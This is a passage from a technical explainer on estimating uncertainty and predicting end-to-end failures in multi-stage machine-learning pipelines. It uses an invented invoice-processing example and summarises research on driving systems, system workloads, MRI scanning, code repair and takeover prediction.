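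The benchmark covers only two datasets of labelled images, and its ImageNet models had already trained on a very large collection. Epistemic uncertainty might be clearer in a model trained on a few thousand invoices. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a later test that requires each estimate to follow its own kind of uncertainty and ignore the other. No current method fully passed, though ensembles came closest. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.985 between a pretrained model's epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty, against 0.312 for a model trained from scratch. Most companies start from a pretrained model, so they should expect the worse result, an epistemic estimate that closely tracks aleatoric uncertainty.

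A failure predictor can still use both estimates. If they overlap heavily, the second adds little but does little harm, and the company can drop it if the predictions are just as good without it. But the name "epistemic" doesn't establish what causes the failures. Suppose the extractor's "epistemic" feature is high on most failed invoices, so the company spends three months collecting new layouts. If the feature was responding to poor scans, that work is wasted. To check, the company could ask suppliers for clean copies of 50 failed invoices and run them again. If most now succeed, poor scans were the problem.

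Wizgall and colleagues warn that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor test of whether an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is correct, because an estimate can do well on the test without being correct. This weakness matters less to a company that only wants to predict which payments will be wrong.

### Uncertainty about the domain

Aldoma and colleagues argue that separating the two kinds of uncertainty better would still not be enough. Most methods measure the uncertainty in p(y | x, D), the probability of an answer y given an input x and training data D. They assume that x is a valid input. If someone uploads a restaurant menu, the field extractor may return the restaurant as the supplier and the price of the set lunch as the amount, both with high confidence.

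The position paper therefore calls for a model of the inputs as well, p(x | D), which would give the menu a very low probability. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D)

Aldoma and colleagues claim that only this joint distribution represents uncertainty coherently. The menu example makes a strong case for checking inputs, but the joint probability is less useful as a feature, because it can be equally low for a rare layout that is easy to read and for a common one with a smudged total. A failure predictor would do better with the two factors separately.

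Estimating p(x | D) for whole pages is also hard, since a model has to learn what invoices look like in general, not just where to find the amount. Distance from the training data is a substitute that is easier to compute. Many researchers would call that distance an epistemic feature, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. A simpler check for the invoice system is a small classifier that predicts whether the page is an invoice.

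### Features from two stages of a driving system

In an earlier driving study, *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared many of these features on a two-stage model. The model first predicts what another road user will do (go straight, turn left, turn right or stop) and then predicts the path. The researchers trained an ensemble of five such models on recordings from a junction in China.

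The ensemble's top probability, the simplest feature, was the best predictor of wrong manoeuvres, with an AUROC of 0.918. Total entropy scored 0.911, average entropy 0.903, and mutual information, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, 0.864. The top probabilities of the ensemble's five members, each used alone, scored between 0.858 and 0.867, so the ensemble helped more by improving top probability than by providing mutual information as a new feature.

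Mutual information rose in unfamiliar places. At a junction in Bulgaria that the model had never seen, it was 0.100, compared with 0.068 at the Chinese junction, even though average total entropy was slightly lower (0.299 against 0.318). At an American junction, both mutual information and total entropy rose, and the AUROC of top probability fell to 0.793. A builder who drops mutual information because it ranks failures poorly in familiar places might lose the feature that shows the system has moved somewhere new.

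Features from the first stage were much weaker at finding errors in the second. Shao and colleagues removed the most uncertain cases first and measured how quickly the average path error fell, on a scale where 0 is random removal and 1 is the best possible order. With error measured as the average distance between predicted and true positions, the spread of the predicted paths scored between 0.73 and 0.81, while the manoeuvre features scored only 0.46 to 0.48. This may be because paths contain information about speed and acceleration that the choice of manoeuvre lacks. For the invoice system, the gap is a reason to measure the order matcher's uncertainty directly, even if the text reader already supplies good features.

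The point in a stage where uncertainty is measured also matters. Shao and colleagues tried the same approach on two other prediction methods. With one, the spread of the output paths scored between 0.68 and 0.92. The other grouped its sampled paths into clusters before returning them, and its scores were between 0.23 and 0.39. They suggest that the sampling and clustering may explain the lower scores. If so, the builder should record the candidates before the stage clusters them.

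### Choosing features by cost

Gohil and colleagues tried several ways of measuring uncertainty on three tasks in running computer systems, and found that none was best for all three. The tasks differed enormously in how much time was available and how freely the model could be changed.

| Task | Time for a decision | Preferred measure | Fallback when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the capacity of new servers | Minutes | Bayesian neural network, run repeatedly | Slow simulator, or the designer drops the option |
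| Sharing out processors in a cluster | Milliseconds | Conformal prediction | Standard scaling rule |
| Directing requests to storage drives | Microseconds | Distance from training data | Send the request to both drives |

For server planning, researchers used 1.2 million measurements from four types of Google server to predict how much memory bandwidth a server would need. Six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6% to 8.5% on those types, but 56% to 94% on a new type called Amber. A Bayesian neural network, whose internal weights are ranges rather than fixed numbers, was slightly less accurate on the familiar types (8.7% error). Its advantage was that its reported uncertainty rose from 1.2 gigabytes per second on those types to 15.6 on Amber, where its error was 47.7%.

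Uncertainty was high for only some new servers. When the network was trained on just two server types, Amber again had high uncertainty (15.0), but two other unseen types had uncertainties of 1.9 and 3.4, with errors of only 12.8% and 11.8%. Of those two, the type with the higher uncertainty had the lower error. The measure is good enough for deciding when to run a simulator but too coarse for ranking similar cases.

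The cluster task used Sinan, an existing model that allocates processors so that an online service responds quickly enough. Sinan's training data covered loads of up to 150 users, and beyond that range missed response-time targets rose from 5% at 200 users to over 22% at 450. Gohil and colleagues treated the model as fixed, so they could not replace it with a Bayesian one. They instead used conformal prediction, which builds an interval around each new prediction from the model's errors on past cases. Their version used 3,850 past cases and gave more weight to those most like the new one. When the interval was wider than 15% of the prediction, the system switched from Sinan to a standard scaling rule.

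This reduced missed targets by 2% to 11% with similar processor use. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4% to 16%, but used 760 megabytes of memory and 98.3% of the processor's time. A very cautious scaling rule had the fewest missed targets but used up to three times as many processors, so anyone judging an uncertainty measure should also compare it with always using the fallback. Conformal prediction normally comes with a guarantee about its error rate, but only if new cases resemble past ones. Overloads don't resemble past cases, so in this test the width of the interval is better understood as a useful score without that guarantee.

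In the storage task, a small model called Heimdall predicts whether a drive will be slow to respond. A Bayesian network took 238 microseconds per request, longer than a typical request itself, which takes roughly 100. Conformal prediction took about 500 microseconds with 1,000 past cases. With 100 cases it was faster, but it was useless because it marked 99.84% of requests as uncertain. The distance method took about 7 microseconds.

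Gohil and colleagues compared two distances for deciding which requests to flag. The Mahalanobis distance flagged 17.25% of requests and reduced the average delay by 18% and the delay of the slowest 0.1% by 57%. The Euclidean distance, which takes less computation, flagged only 5.22% and reduced these delays by 12% and 56%. They prefer the Euclidean distance because every flagged request takes up both drives.

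Their results are unusually relevant to whole systems because they measured delays and missed targets as well as the model's accuracy. They acknowledge that their approach can indicate whether a model might be wrong but not why. The company can wait several minutes for each invoice, so none of these measures would be too slow. Its choice is limited by the price of each extra run and its access to the models.

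### Ordinary code and closed models

A stage made of ordinary code produces no probabilities, but it can still produce other signs of uncertainty. If the order matcher is a set of rules, the company can record how many orders matched, how much better the best match was than the next, which rule decided the result, and whether the code filled in a missing value. It can also record failed checks, such as line items that do not add up to the total.

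The builder can also run the code again with a plausible alternative. If the text reader's second choice for order 4411 is 4417, the matcher can look up both. If both are open orders from the same supplier for similar amounts, that is a clear warning, even though the matcher found an exact match for 4411. For the German invoice, the program can read 1.250 under both English and German conventions and record whether the amounts differ. This feature would catch a failure that the others miss, but only if someone has thought of German number formats.

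A company using a closed commercial model may see only an answer and perhaps a score, as Gauthier Melançon did with her form reader. It cannot switch off parts of the network or train five copies, but it can still measure the scan's quality, alter the page slightly and read it again. Gohil and colleagues also recommend conformal prediction and distance measures for models that nobody can change. Conformal prediction needs the correct answers for a separate set of past cases, which they put at 10% to 20% of the data. Their distance measure for Sinan used numbers from inside the network, which a vendor may not provide, but the one for Heimdall used only the model's inputs.

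The company probably won't know which pages the vendor trained on, but it can use a freely available image model to turn each page into numbers and measure how far a new page is from those the reader has handled correctly. It can also use a second vendor's reader. Readers from two vendors are likely to share fewer mistakes than two copies trained on the same pages, though the same stain may cause both vendors' readers to fail.

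If each reading costs one cent a page, reading 10,000 single-page invoices once costs 100 euros and reading them five times costs 500. Rereading only the pages with low scores would cost less, but it would miss the confident mistakes that the extra readings are meant to find. The company could instead reread every invoice above 1,000 euros and a random sample of the rest, which could catch some of these mistakes.

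## Calculating the system's risk from the errors of its stages

If the company knows how often each stage makes errors, it can calculate how often to expect the whole system to fail. To do this, it also needs a rule for when a stage error ruins a payment and an assumption about how often errors fall on the same invoice.

### The range of possible totals

Suppose any stage error ruins the payment and nothing else does. Each stage makes errors on 200 of the 10,000 invoices. If all three make their errors on the same 200, then 200 payments are wrong, or 2%. If no two errors fall on the same invoice, 600 payments are wrong, or 6%. For stage error rates p₁, p₂ and p₃, the rule is

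largest of p₁, p₂, p₃ ≤ system failure rate ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃

Errors are independent if an error at one stage makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. A payment is then right only if three separate 98% chances all come good, so the failure rate is

1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588

or 5.88%. That is 588 wrong payments, but the company sees 500.

An invoice with two errors causes only one wrong payment, so it makes the total number of wrong payments one lower than the total number of errors. An invoice with three errors makes it two lower. The 600 errors could therefore lead to 500 wrong payments if 100 invoices had two errors each, if 50 had three, or if there was a mixture. If 100 invoices had two errors each, they could all combine a reader error with an extractor error, or all combine an extractor error with a matcher error. The observed 5% is consistent with any of these cases.

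It also fits independent errors, some of which do no harm, such as the garbled slogan. In that case, 588 invoices contain an error, but 88 of them are still paid correctly. A payment can also fail when every stage meets its specification, as with the German invoice for 1.250 euros. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to check the output of every stage, preferably on the known failures, because a random audit of 500 invoices would include only about five with two errors.

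The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of stage reliability. *PASC* (2026) considers three stages that each return a set of possible answers containing the right one 90% of the time. It gives the chance that all three sets contain the right answer as 72.9%, which is 0.9³ and holds if the stages are independent. With no assumption about dependence, that chance could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, so a joint guarantee for several stages has to allow for the worst case.

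### Shared causes

Errors often coincide because they have the same cause. Suppose 4% of the scans are poor, and each stage makes errors on 30% of the poor scans and 0.83% of the good ones. That still comes to 2% of all invoices for each stage. If errors are independent within each group, the failure rates are

poor scans: 1 − 0.70³ = 65.7%

good scans: 1 − 0.9917³ = 2.5%

This gives 263 wrong payments among the 400 poor scans and 238 among the 9,600 good ones, or about 5% overall. One shared cause could therefore explain the gap between 588 and 500. The separate counts are also more useful to the company than an average, because they show that clerks who check only the 400 poor scans would catch more than half of the wrong payments.

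In a chain where any error is fatal, a shared cause reduces the failure rate, because it piles errors onto the same invoices. With a backup it does the opposite. Suppose the company adds a second text reader with the same error rates, and a misreading gets through only if both readers make one. Under independence that happens on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of invoices, or four in 10,000. With the poor scans it is

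0.04 × 0.30² + 0.96 × 0.0083² = 0.37%

or 37 in 10,000. Assuming independence was slightly pessimistic for the chain, but it is wrong by a factor of nine for the backup, in the dangerous direction.

Positive dependence also makes things worse when the stages' uncertainties are spreads around a number. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives two formulas for a pair of AI agents working in sequence:

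independent: σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

worst case: σ = σ₁ + σ₂

For a coding agent and a web-browsing agent with spreads of 0.031 and 0.065, the combined spread is about 0.072, or 0.096 in the worst case. The paper recommends reporting both figures and using the worst case where safety is critical. Its spreads describe uncertainty in the agents' evaluation scores rather than how often the agents fail, but reporting a range is good advice for failure rates too.

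Measurements from real systems suggest that no default assumption about how stages depend on each other is safe. In *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) added echo, noise and other distortions to speech recordings and measured how the uncertainty of a speech recogniser's two stages changed. They compared the changes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. With one of their two uncertainty measures, tau was between −0.09 and 0.14 for one version of the recogniser and between 0.32 and 0.71 for another. The two versions used different models and recordings in different languages, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

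How the stages are connected may also matter. In a system that follows people through a video, the two stages' uncertainties were somewhat related when the second stage received only the first stage's output, but mostly unrelated when it also received information from the picture. Errors may behave differently from uncertainty scores, but the invoice company could run the same comparison on its own logs.

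### Passing samples through the stages

To choose which invoices to check, the company needs to track the uncertainty for each invoice from stage to stage. In one method, propagation by sampling, a program draws many plausible outputs from one stage, runs the next stage on each, and measures the spread of the final results.

Suppose the text reader gives the last digit of an order number a 55% chance of being 7, 40% of being 1 and 5% of being 4. The program draws 100 versions of the page. Orders 4417 and 4411 are both open and 4414 does not exist, so about 55 runs pay order 4417, 40 pay order 4411 and five find no match. The system would actually pay 4417, so the estimated risk is about 45%. If the same uncertainty applied instead to a letter in the supplier's slogan, all 100 runs would make the same payment and the estimated risk would be zero. Nobody has to specify which fields matter,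 because uncertainty that doesn't affect the payment doesn't add to the estimated risk.

*CUTE-MRI* (Fischer, Morshuis et al., 2025) uses this method to decide when an MRI scan can stop. A quick scan leaves gaps in the data, so many images fit the data. A model generates 20 of them, a second network outlines the relevant tissue in each, and ordinary code calculates a result from each outline, such as the volume of cartilage at the kneecap. The standard deviation of the 20 results is the raw uncertainty.

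They found that such raw estimates are poorly calibrated, so they correct them with conformal prediction. For past patients whose true result they know, they divide the error of each prediction by its standard deviation. They then choose a multiple, q, large enough to cover the desired share of these ratios, and report

average result ± q × standard deviation

The scan continues until this interval is narrow enough (0.5 cubic centimetres for cartilage). Fischer and colleagues tested this on complete scans by revealing the data a little at a time.

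The outlining network gives only one answer per image, so its mistakes add nothing to the spread. The correction makes up for them on average, because q comes from errors in the final result. But it stretches every interval by the same factor, so it cannot identify a patient whose cartilage the network outlined badly. The invoice company should therefore draw samples from the extractor and matcher too, if those stages provide probabilities. One draw per stage in each run is enough, so 20 final results require only 20 runs of each stage.

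Péron, Calafiura and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN*, explain why a simple formula can't replace the repeated runs. ACORN reconstructs the tracks of particles from the marks they leave in a detector. One stage discards unlikely connections between marks and the next scores those that remain. If X₁ is the output of the first stage and X₂ the output of the second, then

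variance of X₂ = variance of E[X₂ | X₁] + average of Var[X₂ | X₁]

The first term measures how much the second stage's average answer changes as its input varies, and the second measures the variation that the second stage adds itself. (The paper labels them the other way round, but the first term is zero when X₁ is certain, so it must be the inherited part.) Both terms depend on how the second model responds to every possible input, which nobody can write down for a large neural network, so knowing the variance of X₁ is not enough to calculate either term. On an invoice, for example, one changed digit may make no difference or may assign the payment to a different order.

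Péron and colleagues ran the first stage 100 times with dropout and passed each result on. If a connection remained in only 47 of those runs, they calculated its uncertainty from those 47 scores. That is reasonable for studying scores, but estimating failure also requires counting the 53 runs in which the connection was missing. For the same reason, the invoice company should count runs that find no matching order.

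Sampling has two weaknesses as a way to estimate the risk of failure. If the true chance of a wrong payment is 5%, all 20 samples will look fine 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so estimating small risks takes hundreds of runs. And if the reader is 99% sure of the wrong order number, about 99 of every 100 samples will repeat the mistake.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network replaces the repeated runs with tables of probabilities. Each node represents something that can vary, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its causes' values. The example with poor scans is a small Bayesian network, with arrows from scan quality to the three stages and from the stages to the payment.

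The calculation also works backwards from a known error. If a payment turns out to be wrong, the chance that its scan was poor rises from 4% to 52% (263 out of 501). If a clerk finds a reader error, the chance of an extractor error on the same invoice rises from 2% to 18%.

*Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* uses larger networks to describe a perception system that finds objects, estimates distances and labels every pixel of a street image. In the end-to-end design, the three tasks share a base neural network and are trained together, so one node for epistemic uncertainty affects all of them. In the component-based design, each task has its own neural network and its own node for epistemic uncertainty. Each task also has a node for aleatoric uncertainty in both designs.

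Every node has two values, low and high. The researchers set the boundary at the lowest uncertainty of any test example that the model got wrong, then counted how many examples were above it. In the end-to-end design, epistemic uncertainty was high 18% of the time and the object detector's aleatoric uncertainty 16%. If only the aleatoric kind was high, the detector's output was highly uncertain 64% of the time, and if only the epistemic kind was high, 61%. If both were high it always was, and if neither was it never was. The chance of a highly uncertain output is therefore

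0.82 × 0.16 × 0.64 + 0.18 × 0.84 × 0.61 + 0.18 × 0.16 × 1 = 0.205

The network repeats this calculation for distances, then pixel labels, then planning. When the distance estimate had high aleatoric uncertainty, the chance of highly uncertain planning was about 10% lower in the component-based design.

The tables also show why the two designs cross over at about 0.7. The end-to-end design starts with a higher chance of uncertain planning, but as the share of highly uncertain distance estimates goes from zero to 100%, that chance rises by only about 16 percentage points, compared with about 33 in the component-based design.

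The researchers did not train a planner, and their results depend heavily on how they filled in the tables. In the component-based design, the chance of uncertain planning is 0, 0.34, 0.66 or 1, values that appear to come from simply counting how many of the three tasks are uncertain. A single confident mistake in the test data could also move the boundary between low and high uncertainty far. The results give the chance of highly uncertain planning, which is not the same as the chance of a crash. To calculate its risk of failure, the invoice company should make the last node "payment right or wrong" and fill in that node's table from audited invoices.

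A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, which is a problem if the matcher can send a page back to the reader. The company can solve this by adding a second copy of each stage to the network for the second attempt, provided it limits the number of attempts.

### A pipeline that repairs code

Mezzi and colleagues calculated the success rate of a pipeline that finds and repairs security flaws in software. A classifier marks code as vulnerable, a fixer tries to repair it, and the same classifier checks the result. The classifier's recall, r, is the share of vulnerable samples it finds, and f is the share of those that the fixer repairs. Vulnerable code remains if the classifier misses it or the fixer fails, so the share left is

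(1 − r) + r × (1 − f) = 1 − r × f

and the pipeline repairs r × f. This assumes that the fixer never damages good code and that the classifier is equally good at judging code the fixer has altered.

They applied the model to AIBugHunter, whose developers had tested its classifier and fixer separately. The classifier had a recall of 86%, and the fixer had a success rate of 44%. At those rates, the classifier should find 756 of 879 vulnerable samples, and the fixer should repair 333 of those. The whole pipeline would therefore repair 38% of the vulnerable samples, so using the fixer's 44% as the pipeline's success rate would overstate it by six percentage points.

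The final check affects how many failures go unnoticed, but not the number of repairs. Under the same model, the classifier misses 123 vulnerable samples at the start and later passes about 59 of the 423 failed repairs as good, so the pipeline treats about 182 vulnerable samples as safe.

Mezzi and colleagues calculate a much more alarming figure, a success rate that could be as low as 3%. They collected 2,328 published recall values for similar classifiers, with a mean of 0.74 and a minimum of 0.07, and calculated the range of results consistent with them. The 3% comes from the lowest recall, and is roughly 0.07 × 0.44. In another of their simulations, with a fixer that repairs half of the flaws it receives, 50% to 67% of the flaws remained, which implies a success rate of 33% to 50%. The 3% is useful as a warning when nothing is known about the classifier, but it is a poor estimate for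 AIBugHunter, whose recall has been published.

The multiplication itself is a more likely source of error, because it assumes that the fixer does equally well on the flaws the classifier finds and those it misses. If 0.44 is the fixer's success rate on all vulnerable code, the pipeline could repair from 30% to 44%, depending on whether the flaws that are easy to find are also easy to fix. Only a test of the complete pipeline would settle this, and the study only simulated one.

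### Judging a stage by the cost to the whole system

*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that an uncertainty measure is meaningful only in terms of how later stages use it. The extended version of January 2026 applies two analyses to driving software and to a system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway.

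The first analysis turns a limit on the system's failures into a requirement for one stage. It starts from

P(cost > c) = Σ P(cost > c | m, s) × P(m | s) × P(s) < α

where s is the type of situation and m is a combination of the stage's uncertainty and its error. The designer chooses the highest acceptable cost, c, and how often the system may exceed it, α. The first factor describes how well the later stages cope, which the designer measures by running them. The inequality then limits P(m | s), how often the stage may produce each combination.

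Here is an invented example. Suppose the company accepts 200 wrong payments in 10,000, and the matcher takes more care with text that the reader marks as unsure. A payment goes wrong on 80% of confident misreadings, 10% of misreadings marked as unsure, and 1% of correct readings. If n of the reader's 200 misreadings are confident, the limit is

0.8n + 0.1 × (200 − n) + 0.01 × 9,800 ≤ 200

so n can be at most 117. The reader therefore has to mark at least 83 of its 200 misreadings as unsure, and the company can test that without running the rest of the system.

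In the driving software, one model predicts the path of the nearest other road user, and a planner and controller choose the car's own path. Deglurkar and colleagues took 12,452 recorded situations from Boston and Singapore, set the prediction's uncertainty by hand to values between 0 and 1, and scored the resulting driving. One planner kept further from the other road user as uncertainty rose, which made its driving safer but worse overall, for example because it strayed from its lane. Another planner, which kept more strictly to its lane, did best at an uncertainty of about 0.5 and worse at lower or higher values, so whether a given uncertainty value helps or harms can depend on the planner.

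In the runway system, a detector finds possible vehicles in aircraft camera images and a tracker estimates whether each one exists. Across 12 landing scenarios, badly calibrated confidence scores from the detector reduced performance most when the tracker used each score directly. The effect was much smaller for two trackers that used the average and variance of recent scores. Improving the tracker may therefore do as much good as calibrating the detector.

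The second analysis measures how large an input error the system can tolerate. The researchers changed the other road user's last recorded acceleration and steering, estimated the average cost for each change, and calculated the share of changes that kept this average below a limit. They compared two uncertainty measures: the spread around the most likely path and the uncertainty about which kind of path the road user would take.

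| Planner | Measure | Errors tolerated, overall driving | Overall cost | Errors tolerated, safety | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | None | 9.2% | 1.44 | 3.6% | 0.46 |
| Keeps its distance | Spread of path | 0% | −0.76 | 3.6% | 0.38 |
| Keeps its distance | Kind of path | 8.4% | 2.90 | 7.3% | −2.63 |
| Keeps its lane | Spread of path | 100% | −0.49 | 0% | 7.77 |
| Keeps its lane | Kind of path | 100% | −0.19 | 0% | 8.28 |

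Costs are in hundredths, relative to a planner that knows the other road user's true path, and lower is better. Keeping to the lane tolerated every tested error when judged on overall driving but none when judged on safety, so which design is best depends on the cost used. The practical differences may be small. The safety cost is based on the car's smallest distance from anyone else, so if those distances are in metres, the best and worst designs differ by about 11 centimetres on average.

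In the runway system, using uncertainty brought no clear benefit. The uncertainty-aware tracker that missed the fewest vehicles had a miss rate of 0.204, compared with 0.217 for the tracker that ignored uncertainty, but its false-alarm rate was higher, at 0.079 compared with 0.048. The tracker that ignored uncertainty also tolerated the widest range of changes in image brightness on both measures. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that no tracker can do much to recover when the detector fails to detect a vehicle at all.

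Both analyses assume that the system's decisions don't affect its later inputs. This assumption fails in driving whenever another driver reacts to the car. It can fail even in the invoice system. If the system pays an invoice for order 4417 against order 4411 and closes 4411, it won't be able to match the genuine invoice for 4411 when it arrives a week later.

### When to calculate

Calculation is most useful when the company has few recorded failures. If the company changes its text reader, for example, it can test the new one on 1,000 labelled pages within days and recalculate the risk, long before it has complete payment outcomes. The size of the test limits how precise the result can be. If the reader makes errors on 20 of the 1,000 pages, its true error rate could easily be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%.

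Calculation may be the only way to estimate the rate of very rare failures, but it is also hardest to trust when failures are that rare. The backup reader's calculated failure rate was 0.04% or 0.37%, depending on one assumption about shared causes, and a company that has never seen such a failure can't check which figure is right. It should report the range, and plan for the higher figure if a mistake would be serious.

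The company also has to know the system's structure. Three stages in a fixed order, with a clear rule for which errors ruin a payment, are easy to model. If nobody knows which errors are harmless, or how one stage might misinterpret another's output, the company does better to learn from recorded outcomes.

Calculation also helps when someone needs to know why the risk is high. A clerk can act on "the order number may be 4411" more easily than on "risk 45%". *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) makes a similar case for systems that predict a number. It splits the final error into a part from the first model and a part from the second, without access to the inside of either. The invoice company can do something comparable by correcting the reader's text by hand on failed invoices and rerunning the later stages. If the payment is now right, the reader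 caused the failure.

With 500 wrong payments in every 10,000 invoices, the company will soon have enough labels to train a failure predictor on outcomes as well. The predictor can still use the calculated risk as one of its features.

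## Training a predictor of end-to-end failure

A failure predictor learns from recorded outcomes how the stages' measurements relate to wrong payments. Unlike a calculation from stage errors, it requires no assumptions about which errors cause harm or how often they occur together. However, training it requires enough recorded failures, and it can learn only about the kinds of failure in the records.

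### From the logs to a first model

The company starts with a table that has one row for each past invoice and columns for the features from every stage. The last column is the target, which the predictor learns to predict. It is 1 if the system's payment was wrong, whichever stage caused the error, and 0 if it was right.

Logistic regression is a sensible first model. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a number z, and converts z into a risk:

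risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of −4 gives a risk of 1.8%, 0 gives 50% and 2 gives 88.1%. Statisticians call z the log-odds because it equals the natural logarithm of risk / (1 − risk). Training finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely.

A simple model is suitable when the log contains a few hundred failures, and the builder can check whether its weights make sense. For instance, if blur appears to lower the risk, the log may contain payments that clerks had already corrected. Boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, can find more complicated patterns. They are harder to check, so they are worth using only if they predict clearly better on test invoices.

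The choice of test invoices matters as much as the choice of model. Suppose one supplier sent 40 invoices with the same confusing layout, and 30 of the payments were wrong. A random split would put some of the 40 in the training data and some in the test data, so the predictor could do well just by recognising that supplier. Training on January to August and testing on September to November shows how the predictor does on later invoices, and keeping all of a supplier's invoices on one side of the split shows how it does on new suppliers. The company will meet both situations, so it should run both tests.

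The invoices should also be ones that none of the stages were trained on. A field extractor makes fewer errors on the pages it was trained on, so a predictor that learned from those pages would underestimate the risk. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, addressed this problem in predicting the errors of a single component. He used about 16,000 street pictures to train a model to label every pixel. He then recorded the model's errors on another 16,000 pictures and trained the error predictor on those errors. However, this leaves the labelling model with only half of the training pictures.

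### Four groups of invoices

Here is an invented example with two yes-or-no features. Let b = 1 if the scan is blurred, which is an aleatoric feature, and d = 1 if the extractors disagree, which is an epistemic one. After training on past invoices, the company has the formula

z = −4 + 2b + d + 3bd

The last term counts only when the scan is blurred and the extractors also disagree. The next 10,000 invoices fall into four groups.

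| Scan blurred | Extractors disagree | z | Risk | Invoices | Expected wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −4 | 1.8% | 8,570 | 154 |
| Yes | No | −2 | 11.9% | 600 | 72 |
| No | Yes | −3 | 4.7% | 550 | 26 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 88.1% | 280 | 247 |

Before rounding, that comes to about 498 wrong payments. The order matcher, the last stage, gives every one of the 10,000 invoices a score of 0.95. That score is almost perfectly calibrated, because about 95% of the payments are right, but it can't help anyone decide which invoices to check. Clerks who use it to pick 280 invoices are choosing at random and should find about 14 wrong payments, compared with 247 if they check the 280 with the highest predicted risk.

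Checking the 600 other blurred scans would bring the total to 318 wrong payments found in 880 checks. The other 9,120 invoices contain the remaining 180 wrong payments, a failure rate of only 2%. Finding many of those would require giving the predictor a new feature, such as whether the amount changes when read under German number conventions.

With the combined term, disagreement between the extractors multiplies the odds of failure by 2.7 when the scan is clear and by 55 when it is blurred. One possible reason is that the matcher usually catches a wrong amount because it doesn't fit the order, but on a blurred page the order number may be wrong too.

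Without the combined term, logistic regression fitted to the same invoices would give the four groups risks of about 1.3%, 19%, 13% and 73%. The groups would still be ranked correctly, so clerks would check the same 280 invoices first. But the company would expect 13% of the clear scans with disagreement to fail, when under 5% actually do, and might pay clerks to check hundreds of invoices for little benefit. Boosted trees can find such combinations automatically, but the builder has to add them to logistic regression.

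### One predictor or one for each stage

The formula above uses all the features at once. The company could instead train a separate predictor for each stage, all with the final payment as the target, and combine their results.

In the example, a predictor that knows only about blur would give blurred scans a risk of 36% and clear ones 2.0%. A predictor that knows only about disagreement would give 33% when the extractors disagree and 2.5% when they agree. Averaging the two gives

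blurred and disagreeing: (36 + 33) / 2 ≈ 34%

blurred only: (36 + 2.5) / 2 ≈ 19%

disagreeing only: (2.0 + 33) / 2 ≈ 17%

neither: (2.0 + 2.5) / 2 ≈ 2%

The average ranks the groups correctly but assigns a 34% risk to invoices that fail 88% of the time. Neither predictor takes both features as input, so neither can learn how much the combination raises the risk of failure. The company could fix this by training a small second model on the two predictors' outputs.

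Nevertheless, for cars Kuhn prefers a separate predictor for each input, an approach called late fusion. A joint model may rely so heavily on its best input that it ignores the others. With separate predictors, a team can add or replace an input without retraining the rest, and a remote operator can see which input triggered the alarm. Pictures and short lists of numbers also need different kinds of network. These reasons are plausible for driving, but Kuhn did not compare separate predictors with a joint model. The invoice company has only a few dozen numbers for each case, so a joint model is simpler and can learn the combinations.

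### Predicting takeovers in test cars

Kuhn worked with six months of recordings from BMW's prototype self-driving cars on city roads and motorways near Munich. The recordings contained 2,549 takeovers by either the safety driver or the car's own safety system. He kept the ten seconds before each takeover and randomly picked an equal number of ten-second sequences of uninterrupted driving. For the planned paths and the combined predictor, he used another month of drives and had 2,624 takeovers.

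He trained three predictors, each using the last three seconds of driving. The first uses the vehicle's speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn, recorded ten times a second. The second uses pictures from the front camera. To represent movement compactly, the program takes four pictures one second apart and subtracts each from the next, which makes a car cutting in stand out and removes most of the empty road.

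The third predictor uses the car's planned paths. Every tenth of a second, the car plans its next three seconds, and if the plans keep changing, something may be wrong. In one recording, the car repeatedly planned to change lanes but didn't, and the safety driver took over. On average, planned paths were also more sharply curved before takeovers than in normal driving, and the difference was already visible ten seconds beforehand.

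The vehicle-state predictor was right 78.8% of the time, the planned-path predictor 79.6% and the image predictor 85.1%. Averaging the three probabilities raised accuracy to 89.1%. Even seven seconds ahead, the combined predictor identified over 86% of the takeovers, with false alarms on fewer than 15% of the normal sequences. Each prediction took about 69 milliseconds, fast enough to update ten times a second.

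Kuhn also tried a more conventional uncertainty estimate. He trained five networks to output a steering angle from camera images and used the spread of their outputs as the risk. Its AUROC was 0.635, compared with 0.846 for the vehicle-state predictor and 0.917 for the image predictor. This strongly suggests that recorded failures are worth collecting. But the five networks were substitutes for BMW's software, so their disagreement may not reflect the uncertainty in BMW's own stages. He also trained them only on normal driving, while the other predictors' training data included thousands of takeovers.

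Half of the test sequences ended in a takeover, and the results would be less impressive if takeovers were rarer. If only one ten-second sequence in 1,000 ended in a takeover, and the predictor made one decision per sequence, it would catch about nine of the ten takeovers in 10,000 sequences but raise about 1,500 false alarms, so only one alarm in 175 would be right.

The stated probabilities would also be far too high, because the predictor was trained on data in which half the cases fail. The usual correction is

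true odds = stated odds × (real failure rate / (1 − real failure rate))

If the real failure rate is one in 1,000, the correction turns a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9) into a risk of 0.9% (odds of about 0.009). The company faces the same problem if it trains on 500 wrong payments and 500 right ones.

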